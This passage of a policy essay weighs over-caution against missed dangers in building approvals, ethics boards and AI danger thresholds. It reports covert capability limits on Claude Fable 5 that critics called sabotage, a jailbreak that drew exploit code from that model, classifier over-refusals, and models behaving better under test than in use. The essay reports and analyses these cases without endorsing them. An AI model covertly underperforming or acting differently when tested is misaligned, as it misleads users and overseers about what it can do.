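| Replacing cladding and other external repairs | 8 weeks | 44 weeks, 32% approved (November 2025) | 32 weeks, 93% approved |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 28 weeks, 73% approved (April–June 2026) | 30 weeks, 91% approved |

The approval rates overstate how often applications succeed, because they leave out those that never reach a decision. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 it decided 237 applications for internal refurbishment, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. Only about a third of all these applications succeeded. The regulator also reports that external repair applications submitted in 2026 take just 22 to 26 weeks. This figure probably covers only applications it has already decided, in which case it leaves out the slowest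 ones.

Many of the causes of delay were mundane. In written evidence to Parliament in September 2025, the Building Safety Regulator explained that it had planned to borrow inspectors, fire specialists and engineers from other organisations. Assembling a team took five or six weeks of an eight-week target. The regulator had expected its partners to do more than three-quarters of the work on each application, but its own staff did most of it. The government finalised the detailed regulations about a year late, which also delayed guidance for applicants. Then two private inspection firms failed to carry on under the new system, leaving the regulator responsible for 50 unfinished buildings.

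Applicants were also to blame. The regulator rejected 40% of applications at the first check, often because they lacked information the law requires. In Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), a transcript of a House of Lords debate, the chair of a committee that investigated the delays said some applicants could not show how they had designed their buildings to avoid collapse. In other applications, the applicant's own computer model showed fans pumping smoke into the fire exits. But the chair added that builders had not known what information to provide. G15, a group of London housing associations, also complained of inconsistent decisions.

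An agency has reason to attribute its delays to a lack of staff rather than to fear of blame, so its own account needs checking. The Lords committee did find some over-caution. It thought the regulator had "overcorrected" for the old system by demanding the full design, including features that did not affect safety, before construction.

Delay is a safety risk because residents of a block with dangerous cladding have to live with it until the regulator approves the repairs. In many buildings they also face open-ended bills. Unlike patients who have never heard of an unapproved drug, these residents know what they are waiting for and can complain. In October 2025, an MP said that 22,000 homes were waiting for a decision on repairs and 33,000 new homes were waiting for approval (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

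The government responded quickly, announcing reforms and new leadership in June 2025, less than two years after approvals began. That August the regulator set up a unit with its own inspectors and engineers to handle new buildings, and the government paid for more than a hundred extra staff. The regulator became a separate body in January 2026, according to Socotec Building Control. Ministers also consulted on simpler approval for small jobs, such as replacing fire doors.

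Dame Judith Hackitt, whose review led to the new system, thought some of the criticism was unfair. CIBSE Journal's *BSR ‘not to blame for housebuilding delays’* reports that she told peers the regulator was not to blame for the national housing shortfall and should be "bolder in defending itself". The regulator's figures support her, since the new homes in its queue in August 2025 amounted to about 2.5% of the 1.5 million the government wants built. The delays matter much more in London, where most of the high-rise projects are.

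The improvement after the regulator hired its own inspectors suggests staffing was a large part of the problem. But more inspectors would not by themselves raise the approval rate for new buildings from 39% to 95%. Applicants may have learned what to submit, as they seem to have done at the earlier planning stage, where safety officials objected to 57% of applications in 2022 and 17% in 2024. The new unit also talks to applicants more, so they can fix problems before a decision. Or officials may have lowered their standards under pressure. Final inspections would help show which explanation is right, but no new building approved under this system has reached one.

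### Research ethics boards

A university or hospital usually needs an ethics board's permission to run a study on people. In the United States, federal rules require this for all government-funded research on people, as Hyman explains. The rules grew out of abuses by Nazi doctors, who experimented on prisoners, and by the US Public Health Service, which from 1932 to 1972 watched the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men without treating them.

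Ethics review is quicker than the other kinds of approval. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that reviews in New South Wales in 2012 took an average of 77 days, ranging from 33 to 165. For 32 of those 77 days, the application was with the researchers, who were presumably making changes the committee had asked for.

That range covers different studies, so it doesn't show how far boards disagree about the same study. The more general evidence is also weak. In *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, Silberman and Kahn concluded that review clearly burdens researchers but that nobody could reliably say how much. They made an exception for studies at several hospitals, where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome.

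Suppose a trial needs permission from 20 boards, and each has a 10% chance of taking more than four months. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. So a trial that has to wait for all 20 will usually wait more than four months, even though each board usually decides sooner. The delay does less harm if each hospital can start as soon as its own board agrees.

The best-known estimate of deaths from these delays is by Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, who calculated that holding up ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments, led to 6,538 deaths. Like the estimates for delayed drugs, it depends on an assumption about how quickly doctors would have adopted the treatment, and it covers only a trial whose treatments worked.

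A later book by Whitney makes a broader claim. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the stricter American system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The number of deaths prevented is particularly uncertain, because the system may deter researchers from proposing dangerous studies, and studies that are never proposed leave no record. The number of deaths caused depends on estimates like the one for ISIS-2.

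Defenders of the boards reject this way of counting. First Things' *Human subjects research ethics protections should not be dilluted* (2011) argues that, since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, protecting research subjects has always come before speed. Experimenting on people without their consent wrongs them even if it saves others. This is a good reason to require consent and have somebody check it, but not to make a low-risk study wait months for several boards to read the same form.

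Ethics boards fit the critics' theory of blame better than the bodies that approve reactors or high-rises do. Patients who lose from a late trial rarely know it, and the researchers who do know have a reason not to complain, because they will need the same board's approval for their next study. The account in Astral Codex Ten also attributes the boards' caution to pressure from lawyers, regulators, members of Congress and reporters rather than to the members' own views. But there is less quantitative evidence for the theory on ethics boards than on the other bodies, and the Astral Codex Ten account comes from a critic's book.

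### Telling fear from a shortage of staff

Either fear of blame or a lack of staff can leave an application waiting for a year. A record of where the time went helps to tell which is responsible. If a file sits unopened, the agency probably needs more reviewers. If it keeps going back to the applicant, the application may be poor or the rules unclear. Fear is more likely when reviewers have the information they need and still ask for more, but an outsider can rarely tell when they have enough.

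Reviewers' hours reveal more about over-caution than waiting times do, because extra staff can shorten the wait without reducing the work. The NRC has been trying to speed up its reviews of applications to raise the power of existing reactors. In early results, reviewers spent 45% less effort on each application and schedules were 40% shorter. Reviewers must therefore have been doing avoidable work, although some of the saving came from better computer models and from utilities combining analyses they used to submit separately. Reviewers may have done the avoidable work out of habit as much as fear of blame.

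Unclear rules can make a fearful official more cautious. If nobody has said how much evidence is enough, the safest course for the official is to ask for everything. A written standard gives the official some protection if a building later fails. Clear guidance can therefore reduce delay even where fear is part of the cause, so its success doesn't prove that fear was absent.

A long queue also spreads the blame, because no official has to sign for a six-month wait for an inspector as they would for a refusal. Legislators who underfund an agency can block good projects through these delays and then criticise the agency for being slow.

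Letting industry do some of the checks relieves an overstretched agency but can lead to wrongful approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which it approved in 2017. The aircraft's software could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Government engineers might have missed the flaw too, but Boeing's employees had to judge an aircraft that their employer wanted to sell. The inspectors who checked high-rises before Grenfell had a similar conflict of interest, because they depended on builders for work.

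## What do the first decisions about AI danger thresholds show?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish policies that tie extra safeguards to danger thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Under both, the company judges its own models. In June 2026 the US government began restricting models too. These are the main decisions discussed here:

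| Date | Decision | Who decided | Stated grounds | What users lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | It could not rule out that the model needed them | Answers on a narrow range of topics linked to weapons |
| July 2025 | "High" biological rating for ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Answers to some questions about biology and chemistry |
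| June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Both models, for most users for nearly 19 days |
| June 26 to about July 8, 2026 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | White House offices, with OpenAI's agreement | Security concerns | Early access, for all but about 20 partners |
| November 2026 | Threshold for AI-accelerated research met | Anthropic | Expected future progress | No model or feature directly |

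### Restrictions without proof of danger

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold for these safeguards. But its policy also required them for any model it had not shown to be well below the threshold, and it could no longer show this for Opus 4.

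Under most threshold schemes, a model passes if the assessor cannot decide whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy instead applied the restrictions when there was doubt. Anthropic accepted in advance that this rule would sometimes restrict models that are not dangerous.

The restrictions were a fairly small burden on users. One part of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft by sophisticated criminals. The other part makes the model harder to misuse, and Anthropic expected it to cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also started putting the safeguards in place when its newest model did not yet need them.

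OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. A model counts as "High" risk in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could, but applied the safeguards for "High" risk models as a precaution. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5 that August. The agent did about as well on the company's tests of dangerous capabilities as o3, a model OpenAI had released that April without the "High" rating. So OpenAI may have required less evidence of danger than before, although the agent's access to the web could have made it riskier in ways the tests didn't measure.

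Neither decision was necessarily over-cautious, even if both models were harmless. The level of risk that justifies a restriction depends on how much the public would lose if the model were safe. If a narrow filter would lose the public 1 unit of benefit when the model is safe and prevent 100 units of harm when it is dangerous, a company should apply it at any risk above about 1%. If the only available restriction is a complete withdrawal, which would lose 25 units, the risk has to be above 20%. Weak evidence of danger can therefore justify a filter but not a withdrawal.

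This assumes that the filter works. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. It also raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company that restricts a model early can still overestimate how well the public is protected.

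Users have had more success against restrictions on AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model covertly limited its help with such research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it backed down within a day or so. A user who did not know about the limits could have mistaken them for the model's ordinary failures and would not have known to complain. The people affected were also numerous, expert and used to arguing in public, unlike a student who gets no answer to a question about a toxin.

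### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence for both. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users that evening.

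In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given their evidence only verbally. The government did not publish the order either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. By contrast, when the FDA turns down a drug, it normally gives the company a list of deficiencies.

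Most of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

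If those results are right, attackers could still get the help described in the Amazon report from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn, so the withdrawal looks like a false trigger. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but anyone with access to the other models and the report could check its claim. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

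There is still a case for a short pause, because when officials received the report, they could not know whether the same method would unlock something worse. Suppose Fable 5 would be useful for about six months before a better model replaced it. A 19-day pause would then lose about a tenth of its benefit. With the earlier figures of 25 units of benefit and 100 of harm, the pause would forgo 2.5 units if the model is safe. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 2.5 / (2.5 + 100), or about 2.4%, and the pause removes the danger.

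But officials did not need 19 days to find out whether other models could do the same, because Anthropic had already checked this, at least roughly, by the evening of June 12. A pause of a few days for the government to repeat the test would have been much easier to defend. Officials also did not need to take the model away from everyone to investigate a single jailbreak, although a ban on foreign users had that effect because the company could not verify nationality.

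### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those people could still use the company's older models, so each lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, and few could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Users of Mythos 5 may have lost more, because they were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it again after two weeks. Anthropic gave no figures in either of its statements for lost revenue or unrepaired software.

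Some of the disruption to users continued after July 1. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, which then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block more harmless requests than any earlier model's did. Programmers will notice some of these refusals, but each is a small nuisance, so they have far less reason to campaign against the classifier than Anthropic had to fight the withdrawal.

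The company also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. If the promises mattered as much as the classifier, the government was using the export controls partly to bargain with the company.

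Fear of blame might explain the withdrawal. Officials would have looked negligent if they had ignored the Amazon report and an attack had followed. But hostility toward Anthropic might also explain it. The Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

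The process did little to rule out such motives. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Two weeks later the administration also restricted OpenAI, which had its own contract with the Defense Department, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were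 approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected a limit of about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model was below the highest danger level for cyberattacks by the company's own standards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. It also conceded that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

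The government approved a broad launch on July 8, so its restriction lasted about 12 days. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* doubts that it was, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is generally critical of President Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

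The government had formally set out a more orderly system in an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

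This makes the NSA director a threshold body, though not an independent one, because the NSA belongs to the same department that had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Neither of the June restrictions came from this process, which agencies had until the beginning of August to set up. Commerce used export law ten days after the president signed the order, and the White House offices asked OpenAI to wait.

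The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether a developer in the scheme could share a model with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent. But people with quite different politics made similar complaints to Fortune (2026). Thierer expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

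Secrecy about the threshold and a model's score makes it harder for a developer to show that officials restricted a safe model, or for the public to show that officials let a dangerous one through. The government has reason to keep some of the test secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on questions they had seen, and attackers could learn which capabilities to look for. But it could publish the rules, the reasons for each decision and how long it took without publishing the questions.

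### When an outsider checks the company

The clearest example of a possible missed trigger involves Anthropic's threshold for AI research. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. Anthropic therefore set an early warning threshold at the point where AI had doubled the pace of its progress.

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

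The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%, the true figure has about a 47% chance of being above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower this chance somewhat. Even so, "not yet" misled readers about how close the question was.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, failing to recognize it probably did little harm in those months. But an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so low risk is not a good reason to delay it.

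Anthropic had been more willing to act on doubt in 2025. Had it applied the Opus 4 standard, which was to restrict any model it could not place well below the threshold, a figure so close to two would have been enough to trigger restrictions. The company may have been more reluctant because this threshold concerned its own research rather than a narrow set of users' questions. The threshold was also difficult to measure, because the company's best tests had become too easy to measure how much its models were improving.

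On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over risks a company fails to disclose. The announcement did not in itself take any model away from users, so it was a much easier precaution to accept than withdrawing Fable 5 had been.

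METR had influenced Anthropic before. After reviewing the company's February report, METR (2026) published an updated assessment in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. Anthropic was not required to act on either review.

Anthropic also controlled much of what METR could publish. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a longer study that accompanied the November review, because that evidence could help competitors. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and state its main conclusions freely. Reviewers had less protection in an October review of a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*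 that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, though it cut nothing.

METR would not have lost any sales if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, so one might expect METR to judge it crossed more readily than the company would. Its finding fits that expectation, but it fits equally well with METR being right. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct because most of the evidence is hidden. METR also did not conclude that the models had definitely crossed the threshold, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

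### Power without independence

No independent body with binding power has yet decided whether an AI model crossed a danger threshold. The Commerce Department could force Anthropic to withdraw a model, but its leaders answer to a president whose administration was in a dispute with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict their own models, but they also profited from selling them. METR was more independent, but it relied on Anthropic for access and had no authority over what the company did next. Members of Congress have proposed AI regulators with more power, but none exists yet.

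It is also too early to count errors. Nobody has shown that Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could have given a novice serious help with a weapon, and the absence of an attack proves little because the safeguards may have prevented one. The Fable 5 withdrawal is the strongest candidate for a false trigger, and Anthropic's August report is the strongest candidate for a missed one. The government behind the withdrawal had a quarrel with the developer, while Anthropic was judging itself. A body with neither conflict might have avoided both possible errors or made others.

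## Would an independent body for AI thresholds trigger too often?

A body that restricts AI models before anyone is sure they are dangerous will restrict many harmless ones. It triggers too often only if the danger was too unlikely to justify the restrictions, so we can't tell whether the body is too cautious just by counting false triggers.

### How many false triggers are too many?

Suppose restricting a harmless model does 1 unit of harm to the public and missing a dangerous one does 50. By the same arithmetic as for drugs, the body should trigger when the probability of danger, *p*, is above 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%.

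Now suppose the panel restricts 100 models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous. About 90 of the triggers will be false. Those will do the public 90 units of harm, but the other ten will prevent 500. A newspaper could truthfully report that the panel had been wrong nine times out of ten, even though the panel had no bias and made the right decision every time.

A body can over-trigger only on models below the 2% line, so the harm from over-triggering depends on how many models fall below it. Suppose another 100 models include ten with a 10% chance of being dangerous and 90 with a 1% chance. On average, the public loses 54 units if the body restricts only the ten riskier models, 95 if it restricts none, and 98 if it restricts all of them. A body that always triggered would therefore do slightly more harm than having no body at all.

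The ratio of 50 is only an illustration. If a restriction costs five times as much, the ratio falls to 10 and the line rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

Outsiders would struggle to tell an over-cautious body from an unlucky one. Once a model is restricted, people rarely learn whether it was dangerous. Even if they did, a body that triggered only when the risk was 10% would still have a 12% chance of 20 false triggers in a row. For a body that triggered at a 1% risk, the chance would be 82%. Twenty false triggers in a row would therefore be a reason to suspect over-caution but wouldn't prove it.

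### Reasons to expect over-triggering

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering requiring developers to prove advanced models safe before release, as with drugs. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the history of drug approval to warn that an AI agency would spread the FDA's caution across the whole economy. It repeats the invisible graveyard argument and cites the delays to beta-blockers and the AIDS protest of 1988. The protest is an odd example, because patients were blaming the FDA for a delay.

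The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months a typical AI model stays current. Nobody is proposing ten years of trials for AI, but a month's delay takes up about 8% of the useful life of a model that lasts a year, compared with only 0.4% for a drug that doctors prescribe for 20 years. Users can keep the older model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement, which is larger when models improve faster.

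Many of the people harmed by delaying a model would never know it. Out of Control lists tasks a delayed model could help with, including reading medical scans, speeding up drug discovery and finding software vulnerabilities. A patient whose disease a better model would have caught, like the imaginary child on FDAReview.org, would not know there was anything to complain about.

Vague dangers make it harder for an official to call a model safe. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further AI. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. An official who fears blame could say yes every time, whereas drug reviewers at least have the result of a completed trial to go on.

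A mandate that mentions only safety would lower the line further. If officials count only half of what users lose from a false trigger, the line falls from 2% to 1%. If they also give missed triggers double weight because they fear an inquiry, it falls to 0.5%.

Some groups might want false triggers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens could lobby a central regulator to slow it down. This worry applies mainly to a regulator with broad powers. Lawyers would find it hard, for example, to persuade a panel that a contract-drafting tool had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. But general hostility to AI could still make triggers popular. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the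 next president to support an AI slowdown.

### Reasons to expect missed triggers

A trigger against a leading AI model affects a developer that knows exactly what it has lost and has the money to fight the decision. In Leaver's model, an applicant like this shifts decisions in its own favour. Customers also notice the loss if the AI model is already on sale. They are less likely to miss an unreleased one, but the developer can tell them about it.

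Even a company that stresses safety may try to narrow the government's power. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to members of Congress that would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic called the proposals sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that they would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

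Limiting the power to large harms is reasonable, but the word "imminent" could cause more trouble. If officials or judges took it to mean "more likely than not", the power could be used only when the probability of harm was above 50%. That would be right only if a missed trigger cost no more than a false one. But the line should not always be as low as 2%, which assumes that a missed trigger costs about 50 times as much as a false one. If a missed trigger causes $1 billion in damage, that ratio holds only if a false one costs $20 million, and taking a popular model away for several weeks could easily cost more.

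AI developers don't oppose every restriction. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement on controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to do this, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A slowdown that applies to everyone leaves each company's competitive position roughly unchanged, whereas a company whose model alone triggers a threshold loses customers to rivals. An executive could therefore sincerely sign the statement and still oppose a trigger against their own company's model.

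Rivalry between countries gives the developer a strong argument. A company can tell politicians that a panel is helping China, and politicians can repeat this without understanding the test results. Carpenter and Ezell also note that countries with looser rules could attract laboratories and data centres, which would give officials another reason to hesitate.

The harm from a missed trigger may come late or go undetected. An attacker might use a model months after its release, together with other tools, and investigators might not find out which model the attacker used. If an official lets through ten models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is. All ten decisions would be wrong by the 2% rule, but most officials who made them would keep a clean record. Letting the models through would also have spared them ten fights with developers.

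Blame is also limited, because an official can lose only one job, whether the model harms 50 people or 50,000. An official who cares only about blame, and expects five times as much for a missed trigger as for a false one, would trigger only if the probability that a trigger is warranted exceeded about 17%. If investigators trace only half of all missed triggers back to the decision, that probability rises to about 29%. So officials can receive much more blame for missed triggers than for false ones and still trigger too rarely, because the public's losses are even more lopsided than the blame.

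But plenty of people are ready to blame officials for inaction. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. They demanded binding standards and independent audits, citing that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents. A few days earlier, Senator Adam Schiff had asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Groups like these could make an official regret even a missed trigger that led only to a near miss, if they found out about it.

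### How AI differs from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell question an FDA for AI mainly because approval regulation may not work at all when officials can't easily define, measure or observe what they are regulating. These difficulties also affect which errors a threshold body would make.

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but developers and users can change an AI model after a review by training it further or connecting it to new software. Ball writes that companies adjust their models almost weekly. Suppose a body reviewed 50 harmless updates a year and had a 2% chance of wrongly restricting each one. It would have about a 64% chance of at least one false trigger a year. If the body ignored updates, it could miss a danger that arose after the original review.

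When a product keeps changing, officials also have less evidence for each decision. Researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but a test of one version of a model may not apply to the next. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This would prevent some missed triggers, but the body would have to make more decisions, and each could produce a false trigger.

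The probability *p* may be little more than a guess. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers can likewise look only for dangers they have thought of, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Both problems lead to missed triggers.

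False triggers can also come from imagining catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell caution that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the most restrictive response, and that officials must also consider how people would respond to the danger. Suppose a panel's experts estimate the risk at between 0.1% and 3%, with an average of 1.5%. Under the 2% rule, the panel would let the model through if it used the average but restrict it if it used the highest estimate. If panels always use the highest estimate, adding another expert can only make a trigger more likely.

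Harm from AI can also spread beyond the people who chose to use it. This makes a missed trigger more harmful, which justifies more false ones. But it makes a restriction in one country less effective, because models released elsewhere can still harm people there. If foreign models would still cause four-fifths of the harm, the effective ratio drops from 50 to 10 and the line rises to about 9%. A national body that ignored this would trigger too often. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that similar rules across countries matter far more for AI than for drugs.

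Hidden development mainly causes missed triggers, because a body can't restrict a model it doesn't know about. An AI company could use a new model internally without announcing it, whereas a company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret, since doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to list it. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model and use it, while a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf. Large training runs need so much computing power that data centres could help officials detect them, but this would help less with many small laboratories modifying existing models.

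A company known to the regulator may still not carry out the required tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies after five years. They also point out that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nobody supervises AI developers nearly as closely. If a body responds to every worrying result with a costly restriction, companies also have a reason to run fewer tests or describe the results vaguely, which could lead the body to miss cases where it should have acted.

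### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A pause is easier to undo than a catastrophe. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and users can often remove the safeguards cheaply. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can still withdraw the model later. So a body should accept less risk from a developer that plans to publish a model's weights than from one that plans to offer the same model as an online service.

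Waiting is worth more if the body learns something in the meantime. Suppose that restricting a harmless model for its full useful life of 12 months costs 1 unit, so a one-month pause costs 1/12. Suppose also that a month of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. With a missed trigger still at 50 units, the pause is worthwhile when

50*p* > (1 − *p*)/12, that is, when *p* > 1/601,

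or about 0.17%. If the tests would catch only half of all dangerous models, the line is about 0.33%. A sensible body might therefore order many short pauses at risks too low to justify a lasting restriction, and well over 95% of them might turn out to be unnecessary.

This doesn't justify a pause in which nobody tests anything, or one that is renewed again and again. Pausing a model for twelve months would lose as much of its benefit as restricting it for its whole useful life. Officials who fear blame have the same reason to extend a pause as drug reviewers have to ask for another trial. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies while a useful model is waiting for clearance. Lorica considers short delays to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise, but doubts proposals to make companies offer a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own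 research. Public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's training systems.

Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments may also find AI rules easier to reverse than rules in other fields, and that experimenting with them would produce knowledge everyone could use. The FDA's powers grew in stages. Under the 1906 law, it could remove drugs from the market but not approve them beforehand. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that if governments learn by trial and error, the worst harms might leave a country in conditions it couldn't easily escape.

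### The bills before Congress

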